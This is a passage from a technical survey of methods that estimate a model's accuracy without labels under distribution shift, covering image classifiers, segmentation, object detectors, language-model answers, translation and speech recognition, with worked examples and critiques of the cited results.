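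**Alignment.** CLIP's similarities are usually so close together that converting them directly into probabilities makes all classes look almost equally likely. FRAP therefore first divides the similarities by a number called the temperature. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "wolf", the probability of "dog" is 51% at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.05 and 99% at 0.01. FRAP chooses the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to the classifier's, on average over the target images. It measures closeness by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

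**Fusion.** FRAP averages the classifier's and CLIP's probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and "wolf" 0.4, while CLIP gives "dog" 0.1 and "wolf" 0.9. The weights are 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 for the classifier and 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 for CLIP. FRAP then uses the fused probabilities, 0.30 for "dog" and 0.70 for "wolf", in place of the missing label.

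An image's score is the sum, over the classes, of the classifier's probability times the fused probability. Here it is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.46. If CLIP's probability for "dog" had been 0.9, the score would have been 0.56.

As in ATC, the user sets a threshold using the scores of labelled source images. The estimated error is the share of target images that score below this threshold.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 groups of target datasets, with classifiers of several designs at different stages of training. With CLIP, its mean absolute error was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, the next best method, and 8.45 for the better version of ATC. COTT uses optimal transport to compare the classifier's predicted probabilities on the target with the class proportions of the source labels.

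FRAP's small lead over COTT depends on the datasets derived from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. COTT was more accurate on ten of the 18 groups. Without the four CIFAR groups, the average error is 5.2 points for COTT and 6.9 for FRAP.

The CIFAR results also look odd. One of the four groups is the standard CIFAR-100 test set, which involves no shift, so ATC should be nearly exact. But the paper reports an error of 12.7 points for ATC and 4.0 for FRAP. ATC's threshold may have been set on training images, where the classifier's confidence would be too high. If so, the comparison shows that FRAP works better with a poor source sample, not that it handles distribution shift better.

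Further tests show how much each part contributes:

| Version | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Treat CLIP's labels as the truth | 10.32 |
| FRAP with CLIP, no alignment | 8.20 |
| FRAP with random probabilities instead of CLIP | 8.10 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, a similar model | 7.32 |
| FRAP with CLIP, temperature fixed at 0.01 | 6.61 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed temperature | 5.65 |

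FRAP had a slightly lower average error than ATC even when random probabilities replaced CLIP's, so much of its performance comes from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold. Choosing the temperature on the target data barely improved the estimates with CLIP and made them worse with SigLIP, and the best version used a fixed temperature. Li and colleagues argue that the alignment step is still useful for outside models whose probabilities are badly scaled.

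FRAP requires classes that the user can name in words and that the outside model recognises. The name can be "golden retriever", for example, but not a factory's internal code for a type of scratch. On digits, where CLIP was a poor match as the outside model, the error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. Users can check for this problem by measuring the outside model's accuracy on the labelled source images, although its accuracy may be lower on the target images.

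The outside model must also make different mistakes from the classifier. If both mistake huskies in snow for wolves, they agree on the wrong answer and the score stays high. Li and colleagues also assume covariate shift with the same classes in source and target, so FRAP doesn't account for changes in how people use a label. They leave open how to choose the best outside model.

### Choosing by access to the model

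The choice of method often depends on how much access the user has to the model. A hospital that buys a classifier may receive only its predicted labels, while the company that built it can inspect the features or retrain the network.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the user needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on altered datasets | Features on the training data, the copies and the target | A labelled seed set, object outlines for new backgrounds, and copies that resemble the real change | The target is further from the training data than any copy, or the two regression models disagree |
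| Rotation prediction | The ability to train a second output | Altered labelled copies and images with a clear upright position | Rotation accuracy is near 25% for some source classes |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Predicted labels; output probabilities for the entropy check | Alterations that preserve the label, and several models to compare | Entropy rises sharply after an alteration, or nearly all images get the same label |
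| FRAP | Output probabilities | A labelled source sample, class names in words, and an image-text model that recognises the classes | The image-text model does badly on the source sample |

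## Methods built for image segmentation and object detection

A segmentation model outlines a structure in an image, such as the liver in a scan, and an object detector draws a box around each object it finds. Few outlines or boxes are exactly right, so the user needs to estimate how well they overlap the true ones. In a hospital, an estimate for each scan is more useful than an average across scans, because one failed outline can affect a patient's treatment.

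### Scores for outlines and boxes

A segmentation model labels every pixel, but the share of correct pixels is a misleading score for small structures. If a structure covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels, a model that labels everything as background is right on 99% of them. The usual alternative is the Dice score, which compares the pixels A inside the model's outline with the pixels B inside an expert's:

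Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The Dice score is 1 if the model's outline and the expert's are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. As *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) notes, a model that predicts only background gets 0. If the model marks 120 pixels, and 88 of them are among the expert's 100, the score is 2 × 88 / (120 + 100) = 0.80.

Two outlines can have the same Dice score but different errors in area. If an expert's outline covers 100 pixels, a model's outline of 100 pixels that shares 80 with it has a Dice score of 0.80 and the correct area. An outline of 120 pixels that shares 88 also has a Dice score of 0.80, but its area is 20% too large. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) found that ranking five models by average Dice score gave the same order as ranking them by average error in tumour volume. For individual patients, however, Dice was nearly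 unrelated to the volume error in millilitres, so a doctor who needs the volume can't rely on an estimated Dice score.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. With a lower confidence cutoff, a detector finds more objects but usually produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found).

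Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over the classes, and usually also over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. For example, if a predicted box has the right size but is shifted left by a fifth of its width, its IoU is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, so it counts as correct at the four lowest thresholds and wrong at the other six.

### Reverse classification accuracy

Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, estimate the quality of an outline by testing whether it works as a training example. A later section covers a similar idea for text. The user needs reference scans with expert outlines, which can be the deployed model's own training data:

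1. Run the deployed model on the new scan to get an outline.
2. Treat this outline as the truth, and build a second segmenter from this scan alone.
3. Use the second segmenter to outline the same structure in every reference scan.
4. Calculate the Dice score of each result against the expert's outline.
5. Take the highest score as the estimate for the new scan.

The most accurate version of the second segmenter, called single-atlas, stretches the new scan to line up with a reference scan and applies the same stretching to the outline. An outline that follows the edge of the liver should then land on the edge of the liver in the reference scan, while one that includes part of the stomach will also cover part of the reference patient's stomach, which the expert left out.

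The following table is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Outline of the liver | Scores on five reference scans | Estimate | True Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly correct | 0.61, 0.84, 0.72, 0.79, 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Includes part of the stomach | 0.38, 0.52, 0.47, 0.49, 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The method uses the highest score because a segmenter built from one patient works only on similar patients. The low scores of 0.55 and 0.61 for the nearly correct outline come from patients with a different build. Averaging all five scores would give 0.70, which is much too low.

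### Results on organs and hearts

Valindria and colleagues tested the method on whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers, with expert outlines of 15 organs and bones. They used three segmentation models and three versions of the second segmenter. The single-atlas version had a mean absolute error of 0.05 to 0.07 on the Dice scale, and its estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.95 or higher. The mean absolute error was 0.12 to 0.17 for random forests and 0.21 to 0.25 for small neural networks, which often failed to learn small organs from one scan.

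Some of these estimates were easy because one model marked no adrenal gland in most scans, which made the true Dice score zero and the estimate automatically zero too. Excluding these scans lowered the correlation for that model from 0.97 to 0.89 and raised the error from 0.052 to 0.065.

Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation*, applied the method to 4,805 heart scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. The estimates correctly classed 95% of the outlines as good or poor, with the boundary at a Dice score of 0.7. The 100 reference scans came from a London hospital and had slices 2 mm thick, compared with 8 mm in UK Biobank. The method can therefore tolerate some difference between reference and target scans.

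The researchers deliberately weakened many of the models to get outlines of varying quality. A new scanner or an unusual disease may cause different mistakes in the outlines, so the error in practice could be larger.

### Similar anatomy and comparable reference scans

Reverse classification accuracy assumes that the structure being segmented looks similar across patients, and that the reference set includes at least one patient similar to the new one. It is better suited to livers and hearts than to tumours, which can appear in many places and shapes. The user doesn't have to choose between covariate shift and label shift.

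If no reference scan is comparable to the new one, even a perfect outline gets a low score. Robinson and colleagues note that too small a reference set can lead to underestimates, which they consider safer than overestimates. A user can measure this effect by treating each reference scan in turn as the new scan, with its expert outline as the prediction. The true Dice score is then 1, so an average estimate of 0.85 means that the method underestimates the score of perfect outlines by about 0.15.

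The estimate can instead be too high if the second segmenter corrects the first model's mistake. When Valindria and colleagues weakened a model to produce failures, the method identified them for most organs but not for the bladder. The bladder is very bright on one type of MRI scan, so even a bad outline seems to have been enough for the second segmenter to learn to recognize a bladder. It then outlined another patient's bladder well, and the estimate was too high.

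Structures that the model misses are a problem if some patients don't have them. Patients are expected to have a liver, so a score of zero is right when the model fails to mark one. When it marks no tumour, the patient may not have one or the model may have missed it, and in either case the second segmenter has no outline to learn from.

### Faster versions

Stretching one scan to fit another is slow, so *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with an in-context segmentation model, which receives one image with a structure outlined and marks the same structure in another image without further training. The paper tests UniverSeg, built for medical images, and SAM 2, a general model for images and video. SAM 2 treats the new scan and a reference scan as two frames of a video and follows the outline from one to the other.

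They also choose the reference scans separately for each new scan. A neural network converts every image into an embedding, and the method keeps the eight reference images whose embeddings are most similar to the new scan's. On liver and chest images, this gave better estimates than random selection and needed fewer reference images.

The original method took about a minute per image, while the faster versions took 0.70 seconds with SAM 2 and 0.37 seconds with UniverSeg. Across ten medical datasets, the faster versions were about as accurate as the original and sometimes better. The original failed completely on microscope images of cell nuclei, whose shapes vary too much for stretching to work, while the SAM 2 version's estimates had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true scores.

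The faster versions may also work for more measures. In a test that used random forests, Valindria and colleagues could not predict the distance between the model's outline and the expert's, with correlations below 0.2. Cosarinsky and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.95 for two such distances on livers, but only 0.48 for one of them on hearts with SAM 2.

These tests don't fully cover missed structures, because Cosarinsky and colleagues kept only the slices of 3D scans that contained the structure. They never tested whether the method can recognise a slice that should have no outline.

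### Estimating Dice from the model's probabilities

For tumours and other irregular structures, a user can estimate the Dice score from the probability that the model assigns to each pixel. Suppose the model marks 100 pixels as tumour, with an average probability of 0.9. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 90 of these pixels are tumour and 10 are not. If the probabilities of all unmarked pixels add up to 20, the model has missed about 20 tumour pixels. The estimated Dice score is 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 10 + 20) ≈ 0.86.

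*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, which corrects for overconfidence separately in each class, because a single correction fits mainly the background, which has the most pixels. MOVAL adjusts the model's probabilities until the estimated Dice score for each structure matches the true score on labelled source scans, then applies the same adjustment to the target scans.

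MOVAL was tested on scans from other scanners or hospitals and on artificially altered scans. Correcting each class separately reduced the average estimation error from 12.9 to 4.7 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for 2D images of the heart, and from 15.4 to 4.7 for 3D scans of the prostate and of brain lesions. The recommended version, which combines three estimators, had errors of 3.4 points in 2D and 7.7 in 3D. The 3D error is higher than the 4.7-point average for the separate corrections, so it is unclear whether combining estimators helps in 3D.

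MOVAL needs the model's outputs for every pixel, while reverse classification accuracy needs only the predicted outline. MOVAL also assumes that a given confidence means the same on the target data as on the source data. Li and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail if the patients or the rules for drawing outlines differ. They recommend labelling a small target sample when the shift is severe.

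Another option is to train a network to predict the Dice score directly. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) describes one such network, SegAE, which takes a CT scan, an outline and the name of the organ as input. Valindria and colleagues object that such predictors need bad outlines in their training data, and that artificially bad ones may not resemble real failures.

A score for the whole image, regardless of how it is computed, may not be enough for a person who has to correct the outline. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that such scores don't specify how much of the image a reviewer should check or what share of the errors would remain unseen.

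### Ranges with a guarantee

Cosarinsky and colleagues also calculate a range that should contain the true Dice score for 90% of scans. They use conformal prediction, which sets the width of a range from past errors. The user needs a calibration set of scans with both model outlines and expert outlines:

1. Run reverse classification accuracy on each calibration scan with 32 reference images. Take the 30th and 90th percentiles of the 32 scores as a provisional range.
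2. Measure how far the true Dice score lies outside this range, counting the distance as negative if it lies inside.
3. Find the distance that about 90% of the calibration scans do not exceed.
4. For a new scan, calculate the provisional range and extend it by that distance at both ends.

If the provisional range is 0.70 to 0.85 and the distance is 0.04, the final range is 0.66 to 0.89. The 90% is an average over all scans, so the ranges can be less reliable for one group of patients.

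The guarantee requires the new scans to come from the same distribution as the calibration scans, so a distribution shift can invalidate it. With SAM 2, the ranges contained the true score for 82% to 95% of test images across ten datasets, and missed the 90% target on four of them. Cosarinsky and colleagues suspect that differences between the calibration and test images caused the shortfall. In a simulation without such differences, the ranges reached the target.

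In another test on liver images, ranges based on 200 calibration images contained the true score only 54% of the time, compared with 78% for ranges based on 1,000. A small calibration set alone shouldn't cause such a large shortfall, because the guarantee holds on average for calibration sets of any size. The calibration images probably differed from the test images, perhaps because many slices came from the same patients.

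An earlier method starts from the pixel probabilities instead (Wundram, Fischer and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control*). It produces many plausible outlines for one image, estimates the Dice score of each, and uses the spread of the estimates to set the range. On photographs of blood vessels in the eye, three of the five ways of producing outlines reached the 90% target. Wundram and colleagues state that the method cannot be applied directly to shifted data.

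### Box stability for detectors

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, estimate a detector's mAP from how much its boxes move when someone disturbs the network:

1. Run the detector on an image and record the boxes.
2. Run it again with dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal features to zero. The share was 15% for the main detector.
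3. Pair the boxes from the two runs so that the total overlap is as large as possible. If one run gives more boxes, the extra ones stay unpaired and don't count.
4. Average the overlap of the pairs, then average over all images. The result is the box stability score.
5. Convert the target's score into an estimated mAP with a straight line fitted on a meta-dataset of altered labelled images.

The idea is that when the features clearly indicate an object, a detector's boxes change little if a few of those features are removed.

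For a vehicle detector, the line explained more than 94% of the variation in mAP across the altered copies. Yang and colleagues then fitted the line on altered copies of nine vehicle datasets, tested it on the unaltered tenth dataset, and repeated this for each dataset. Box stability had an average error of 2.3 points, compared with 4.5 for average thresholded confidence (ATC) and 7.0 for the Fréchet distance. Always guessing 33.6%, the mean of the ten true values, would have given an average error of 4.5 points, so only box stability was clearly useful.

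Its lead was smaller in other tests. For pedestrian detection, its error was 3.3 points, compared with 3.4 for a score based on the entropy of the detector's outputs. For detectors of both people and cars, the errors were 4.3 and 4.7 points. With one other type of vehicle detector, ATC was more accurate.

The method needs at least about 50 target images, because stability is a weak indicator of accuracy on any single image. Yang and colleagues also found that the relation between stability and accuracy holds when the mAP is above roughly 15% but might not hold at 1% or 2%, where the detector misses so many objects that there are few boxes to compare.

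### Using the discarded boxes

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) criticises box stability for ignoring the detector's confidence, giving random results and requiring a second run. Most detectors propose many overlapping boxes, then keep the most confident one in each place. The paper's alternative, PCR, uses the discarded boxes.

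PCR estimates mAP from two scores. The reliability score is high if confident final boxes have many confident proposals around them, which suggests a real object. The consistency score is high if unconfident final boxes closely match the area that their proposals cover. This suggests that the detector repeatedly proposes boxes in a place with no object, so a high consistency score goes with a low mAP. A linear regression fitted on altered copies converts the two scores into the estimate.

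Yoo and colleagues fitted each method on two kinds of altered copies of images. The first kind had strong changes to colour, brightness and rotation, as Yang and colleagues had done. The second had noise, blur, snow, fog and similar corruptions at five levels of severity. The table shows the error in percentage points, averaged over four detectors.

| Copies used to fit the regression | Objects | Average confidence | Box stability | PCR |
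|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alterations | Vehicles | 7.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Strong alterations | Pedestrians | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Corruptions | Vehicles | 11.0 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Corruptions | Pedestrians | 7.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

PCR had the smallest error in every row. Combining it with box stability reduced the error in the third row from 5.7 to 5.2 points.

Yoo and colleagues argue that the corruptions are more realistic, but all the methods did worse with them. The test datasets were real and unaltered in both cases, so the difference comes from the copies. Many of the corrupted copies had a far lower mAP than the real vehicle datasets, which probably distorted the fitted line. Fitting the line mainly on severely damaged copies is therefore a poor choice for a user who expects a moderate change.

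### Stable mistakes and missed objects

Box stability and PCR can both score a wrong box highly. If a detector mistakes a car on a billboard for a real car, the box may stay in place after dropout and have many confident proposals around it. Reverse classification accuracy is less vulnerable to such errors. If a model confidently outlines a kidney instead of the spleen, the outline also lands on the kidney in the reference scans, where it doesn't match the expert outlines of the spleen.

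Missed objects are harder to notice. When fog hides the distant cars in a street scene but the detector still places stable boxes around the near ones, the stability score remains high even if the detector misses half of the cars. *ContextShift* identifies this type of failure by a rise in missed objects and a fall in the number of predicted boxes, while false alarms stay about the same. Without labels, the user can see only the fall in the number of boxes, which could also mean that the streets are emptier. Looking at a few dozen images should show which explanation is right.

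## Methods built for text and speech

Small edits usually leave an image's label unchanged but can change the meaning of a text. For example, deleting "not" from "the film is not boring" reverses the opinion. ODP-Bench left neighbourhood invariance out of its tests on text because there is no straightforward way to alter sentences.

Most methods for text therefore use real labelled datasets from other domains instead of altered copies. A domain here is a kind of text or speech, such as film reviews or phone calls. The user learns from these datasets how the model's accuracy relates to a quantity that can be measured without labels, and assumes the relation also holds for the target.

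Speech falls between images and text in how easily a shift can be simulated. Background noise doesn't change what a speaker said, so a user who knows the noise can add it to labelled recordings and measure the model's accuracy on them. A new accent or subject is much harder to imitate.

### Text classifiers and known domains

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, predicted how much accuracy a text model loses when it moves from one domain to another. Their method works as follows:

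1. Train the model on one domain and measure its accuracy there.
2. Measure how much accuracy it loses on several other labelled domains.
3. For each of these domains, calculate a measure of shift that needs no labels.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the loss from the measure.
5. Calculate the same measure on the target and use the line to estimate the loss.

If the model loses two points in a domain with a measure of 0.6 and six points in one with 0.8, the line predicts a loss of four points for a target at 0.7.

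They compared three kinds of measure:

- **Domain distance.** A second classifier learns to distinguish source texts from target texts. If its error rate is e, the distance is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when it can only guess and 1 when it is always right. It can use either the texts themselves or the features from the deployed model's last layer.
- **Fall in confidence.** This is the drop in mean confidence from source to target, as in DoC. Combined with the fitted line, it amounts to the learned version of DoC that Guillory and colleagues described two years later.
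- **Reverse classification.** The deployed model labels the target texts, and a new classifier trains on those labels. The measure is how much worse the new classifier does than the original on held-out source texts. As with outlines in medical images, the idea is that good labels make good training data.

The first task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. Elsahar and Gallé used 21 categories of Amazon reviews, plus Yelp and IMDB, which gave 506 pairs of source and target domains. The second task, which had 56 pairs, was part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The table shows the errors in the predicted loss, in percentage points.

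| Measure | Reviews, average error | Reviews, largest error | Tagging, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the average loss) | 5.2 | 12.8 | 1.06 |
| Domain distance, from texts | 2.5 | 8.2 | 1.24 |
| Domain distance, from features | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Fall in confidence | 2.9 | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| Fall in confidence, after calibration on the source | 2.7 | 8.1 | 1.12 |
| Reverse classification | 2.9 | 7.2 | 1.08 |

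On reviews, every measure had roughly half the error of guessing the average loss. On tagging, three of the five did slightly worse than guessing, although the paper describes all of them as significant improvements. Tagging losses differed little between domains, so there was little variation to predict.

Domain distance fails when the texts differ in a way that doesn't matter to the task. Elsahar and Gallé added a tag naming the domain to the start of every review. The tag didn't affect whether a review was positive, but it let the second classifier separate the domains perfectly. The error of the distance based on texts rose to 4.35 points, the same as guessing the average loss in this test, and the distance based on features did no better. The confidence measures had errors of 2.8 to 2.9 points. The same problem could arise if a website started adding a standard footer to every review,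 so confidence is a better choice when the second classifier is almost always right.

The method needs labelled test sets from several domains besides the source. Elsahar and Gallé found the error acceptable with as few as three domains. But the target must follow the same line as those domains. This is doubtful if they are all product reviews and the target is sarcastic posts about politics.

The models in these tests were small recurrent networks, which large language models have since replaced for most purposes. The regression approach has lasted longer. *Predicting Temporal Performance Drop of Deployed Production Spoken Language Understanding Models*, a paper from Amazon, builds on it to predict how a deployed model's performance falls over time. For classifiers, a user who can name the changed attributes can also use Mandoline. The next section describes Moreo's tests of other estimators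 on reviews.

### Uncertainty in a language model's answers

A language model that writes out its answers gives no single confidence value for an answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, use these probabilities to estimate the share of correct answers on a new set of questions:

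1. The model answers labelled questions from a few benchmarks.
2. At each token, the user calculates the entropy of the 20 highest probabilities. It is 0.33 if the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%.
3. The user summarises each answer with up to 17 numbers, such as the highest, average and total entropy.
4. A small predictor, such as a random forest, learns to convert these numbers into the probability that the answer is correct.
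5. The user applies the predictor to the model's answers on unlabelled questions and averages the results.

If the predictor gives three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being correct, the estimated accuracy is their average, 60%. This average can be accurate even if the predictor barely separates right answers from wrong ones, because errors in the individual probabilities may cancel. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relation between how well the predictor separated the answers and how accurate the estimate was.

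They tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten benchmarks. Three contain school-level word problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic), three contain mostly harder or competition mathematics (MATH, OlympiadBench and LiveMathBench), and four contain advanced questions in science and mathematics (TheoremQA, SciBench, MatSciBench and GPQA). They trained predictors on each of the 385 possible groups of one to four benchmarks and used them to estimate each model's accuracy on the benchmarks outside the group.

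With one training benchmark, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. With four, it was 6 to 16 points. The choice of benchmarks mattered even more than their number:

| Training benchmarks | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (best single benchmark) | 12.9 |
| LiveMathBench (worst single benchmark) | 26.9 |
| GSM8K and OlympiadBench (best pair) | 8.7 |
| GPQA and LiveMathBench (worst pair) | 25.9 |
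| GPQA, GSM8K, MatSciBench and OlympiadBench (best four) | 8.6 |

The best pair combines an easy benchmark with a hard one, so the predictor learns from many right answers and many wrong ones. Both benchmarks in the worst pair are hard, and the models answered only 14% of the questions correctly on average. A predictor trained on so few correct answers does badly on easier questions.

With the best pair, the error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro say they chose this pair in advance as a plausible choice, but it turned out to be the best of all 45, so most users should expect larger errors. Their other example pair, MATH and SciBench, gave errors of 9 to 19 points. The "unseen" benchmarks also included familiar material, since GSM-Symbolic consists of variants of GSM8K questions.

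The estimates were better for ranking benchmarks than for measuring accuracy. With MATH and SciBench as training data, the estimates for the smaller Gemma 3 model had a correlation of 0.98 with the true accuracies but were still off by 14 points on average. A developer could use them to find the subjects on which the model is weakest, but not to decide whether its accuracy is above 80%.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) was often more accurate than the random forest. When ATC used the highest entropy in each answer as its score, its median error over all training groups was 8 points, compared with 13 for the random forest. The two methods had equal errors on the best pair. However, the researchers tried 17 versions of ATC, some with errors close to 20 points, and a user would have to pick a good one without knowing the results.

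The random forest has the advantage of also learning from scores between 0 and 1, such as an AI judge's ratings of chat answers. Correcting the judge's own mistakes, as Lee and colleagues do, is a separate step. In a test on 11 categories of real user requests, the estimates correlated with the judge's average scores at 0.79 to 0.91 for four of the nine models. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Because the researchers adjusted the estimates for differences between the training sets, the test shows how well the method compares categories, not how accurately it estimates the level of their scores.

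Nobody has explained why the method works for some models and not others, so each user needs to test it on their own model. The method requires token probabilities and labelled questions that range from easy to hard. Changing the prompt, answer format or sampling settings can alter the entropy without changing the accuracy, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the predictor after such a change.

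### Agreement between two answers

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a method that calibrates a reasoning model's confidence without correctness labels. BASC samples two answers to each question from the model and records whether the final answers agree. It then fits a rising step function that converts a score, such as the average token probability, into the rate of agreement. After that, BASC needs only one answer per question to calculate a confidence.

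This confidence measures self-consistency, the probability that a second answer would match the first. Zollo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the calibration error for self-consistency that shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/6), where n is the number of unlabelled questions, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as many questions. The calibration error for correctness is at most the error for self-consistency plus the gap between self-consistency and the true chance of being right, and that gap can't be measured from unlabelled questions.

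The paper is about confidence in individual answers, but a user could average the confidences to estimate accuracy. Over the questions used to fit the function, that average is simply the share on which the two answers agreed. This share can be too low or too high:

- Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every question and never makes the same mistake twice. Two answers agree only when both are right, so they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions.
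- Suppose a model always answers 80% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the rest. Its answers agree on 100% of the questions.

In both cases the accuracy is 80%. In tests with nine reasoning models on five sets of mathematics and general questions, self-consistency tracked correctness and BASC substantially improved calibration. It would fail in a domain where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, for example because it learned an outdated tax rule, and repeating the procedure on questions from that domain would not help.

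### Questions that look the same but need different reasoning

Weighting methods can also fail on text when a small edit changes how to solve a problem. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests an estimator that corrects for observed differences between the MATH benchmark and two sets of altered MATH problems. The edits changed only surface details, such as the numbers, in the simpler set, but changed the logic of the problem in the harder set.

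The estimates were too high for both sets, and more so for the harder one. The correction covers only differences the estimator can observe, and the estimator could not observe the change in logic.

The paper proposes calculating a worst-case accuracy instead. The method needs labelled source questions and the user's judgement of how strongly hidden differences might affect the result. It returns the lowest accuracy compatible with that strength. If the user underestimates the strength, the true accuracy can be lower than the calculated worst case.

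### Translation quality

A sentence can have many good translations, so human raters usually score translations instead of marking them right or wrong. Developers train a quality estimation model on translations that people have scored. The model receives the original sentence and a machine translation, and predicts the score a rater would give. The user then averages the predictions over the target sentences. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has held shared tasks in which research teams compare such models.

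Quality estimation needs no reference translations for the target data, but it depends on scored examples that resemble that data. A model trained on news has few examples of how raters score mistakes in medical leaflets, so it might give a high score to a fluent translation that says "ten tablets" instead of "two". An unfamiliar language causes a similar problem if the model represents its words poorly.

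Correlation with human scores is a common test of these models, but it doesn't show whether the average predicted score is right, because the correlation stays the same if every prediction is ten points too high. A user who needs the average score can check it by having raters score a random sample of the target translations and comparing their average with the predicted one.

### Word error rate

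A speech recogniser converts audio into text, and the usual measure of its performance is the word error rate (WER). As *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) explains, software lines up the transcript with the correct text, using as few edits as possible, and counts the mistakes:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions), I the number of extra words (insertions), and N the number of words in the correct text. If a speaker says "the patient has no known allergies" and the recogniser writes "the patient has known allergies today", there is one deletion and one insertion, so the WER is 2/6 = 33%. The WER can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

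For a set of recordings, the word error rate (WER) is the total number of errors divided by the total number of words in the correct transcripts. Suppose a recogniser makes one error on a one-word clip and none on a 99-word clip. Its WER is 1%, but the average of the two clips' rates is 50%. A user with predicted rates for each clip should therefore weight them by the clips' estimated word counts.

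WER also depends on how the software treats capitals, punctuation and spelling before it compares the texts. *OpenWER* (2026) compares three ways of standardising text across many languages, and the mean WER was 35.7% with one and 43.4% with another. An estimator trained on rates from one program can therefore seem wrong by several percentage points when compared with rates from another.

### Learning to predict errors from audio and text

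One way to estimate the WER without correct transcripts is to train a network on recordings, transcripts and known error rates. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, tested such an estimator on a recogniser it was not trained on. The estimator, trained on the mistakes of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, had a root mean square error of 9.3 points per clip on other TED talks transcribed by Whisper, and 18.8 points on the same talks transcribed by an older type of recogniser.

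Park and colleagues trained estimators on transcripts with artificial errors. They took correct transcripts of TED talks, deleted some words, replaced others with similar-sounding ones (such as "brief" for "grief"), and inserted words. The resulting transcripts had error rates from 10% to 100%.

The table compares the estimators on new domains by their average error per clip over five recognisers. The researchers also tried using a language model to choose insertions, but the artificial mistakes in the table were made without it. The last column shows the error from guessing each test set's true average for every clip.

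| Test speech | Trained on Whisper's mistakes | Best of five trained on one recogniser | Trained on artificial mistakes | Guessing the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business meetings | 36.2 | 32.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 |
| Phone conversations | 35.8 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 27.3 | 11.6 | 21.8 | 11.0 |

Artificial mistakes improved the estimates for meetings and phone calls, but they were still far off. On newspaper text, no estimator in the table did better than guessing the average. A user doesn't know that average, but the comparison shows that the estimators could hardly tell good newspaper clips from bad ones.

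The estimates also depended on the error rates used in training. For newspaper text, which had an average WER of 11%, the estimation error was 10.9 points when the training error rates were 2% to 20%, and 45.9 points when they were 82% to 100%. For meetings, which had an average WER of 41%, training error rates of 52% to 70% worked best. The user therefore needs labelled speech to train the estimator and a rough idea of the target's WER before estimating it.

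### Comparing two recognisers

A second recogniser's transcript can substitute for the correct one. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, calculate the deployed recogniser's WER against this substitute. They also measure the similarity between the audio and the deployed recogniser's transcript, using a model that converts both into embeddings. A regression model trained on labelled speech then predicts the number of errors from these two values.

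Waheed and colleagues tested 41 recognisers on four datasets that they had not used to train the regression. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the true WER first and the estimate second.

| Dataset | Whisper large-v3 | Parakeet TDT 1.1B | Canary 1B | SpeechLLM 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobooks | 4.6 / 5.9 | 3.4 / 6.0 | 4.1 / 6.4 | 15.3 / 16.6 |
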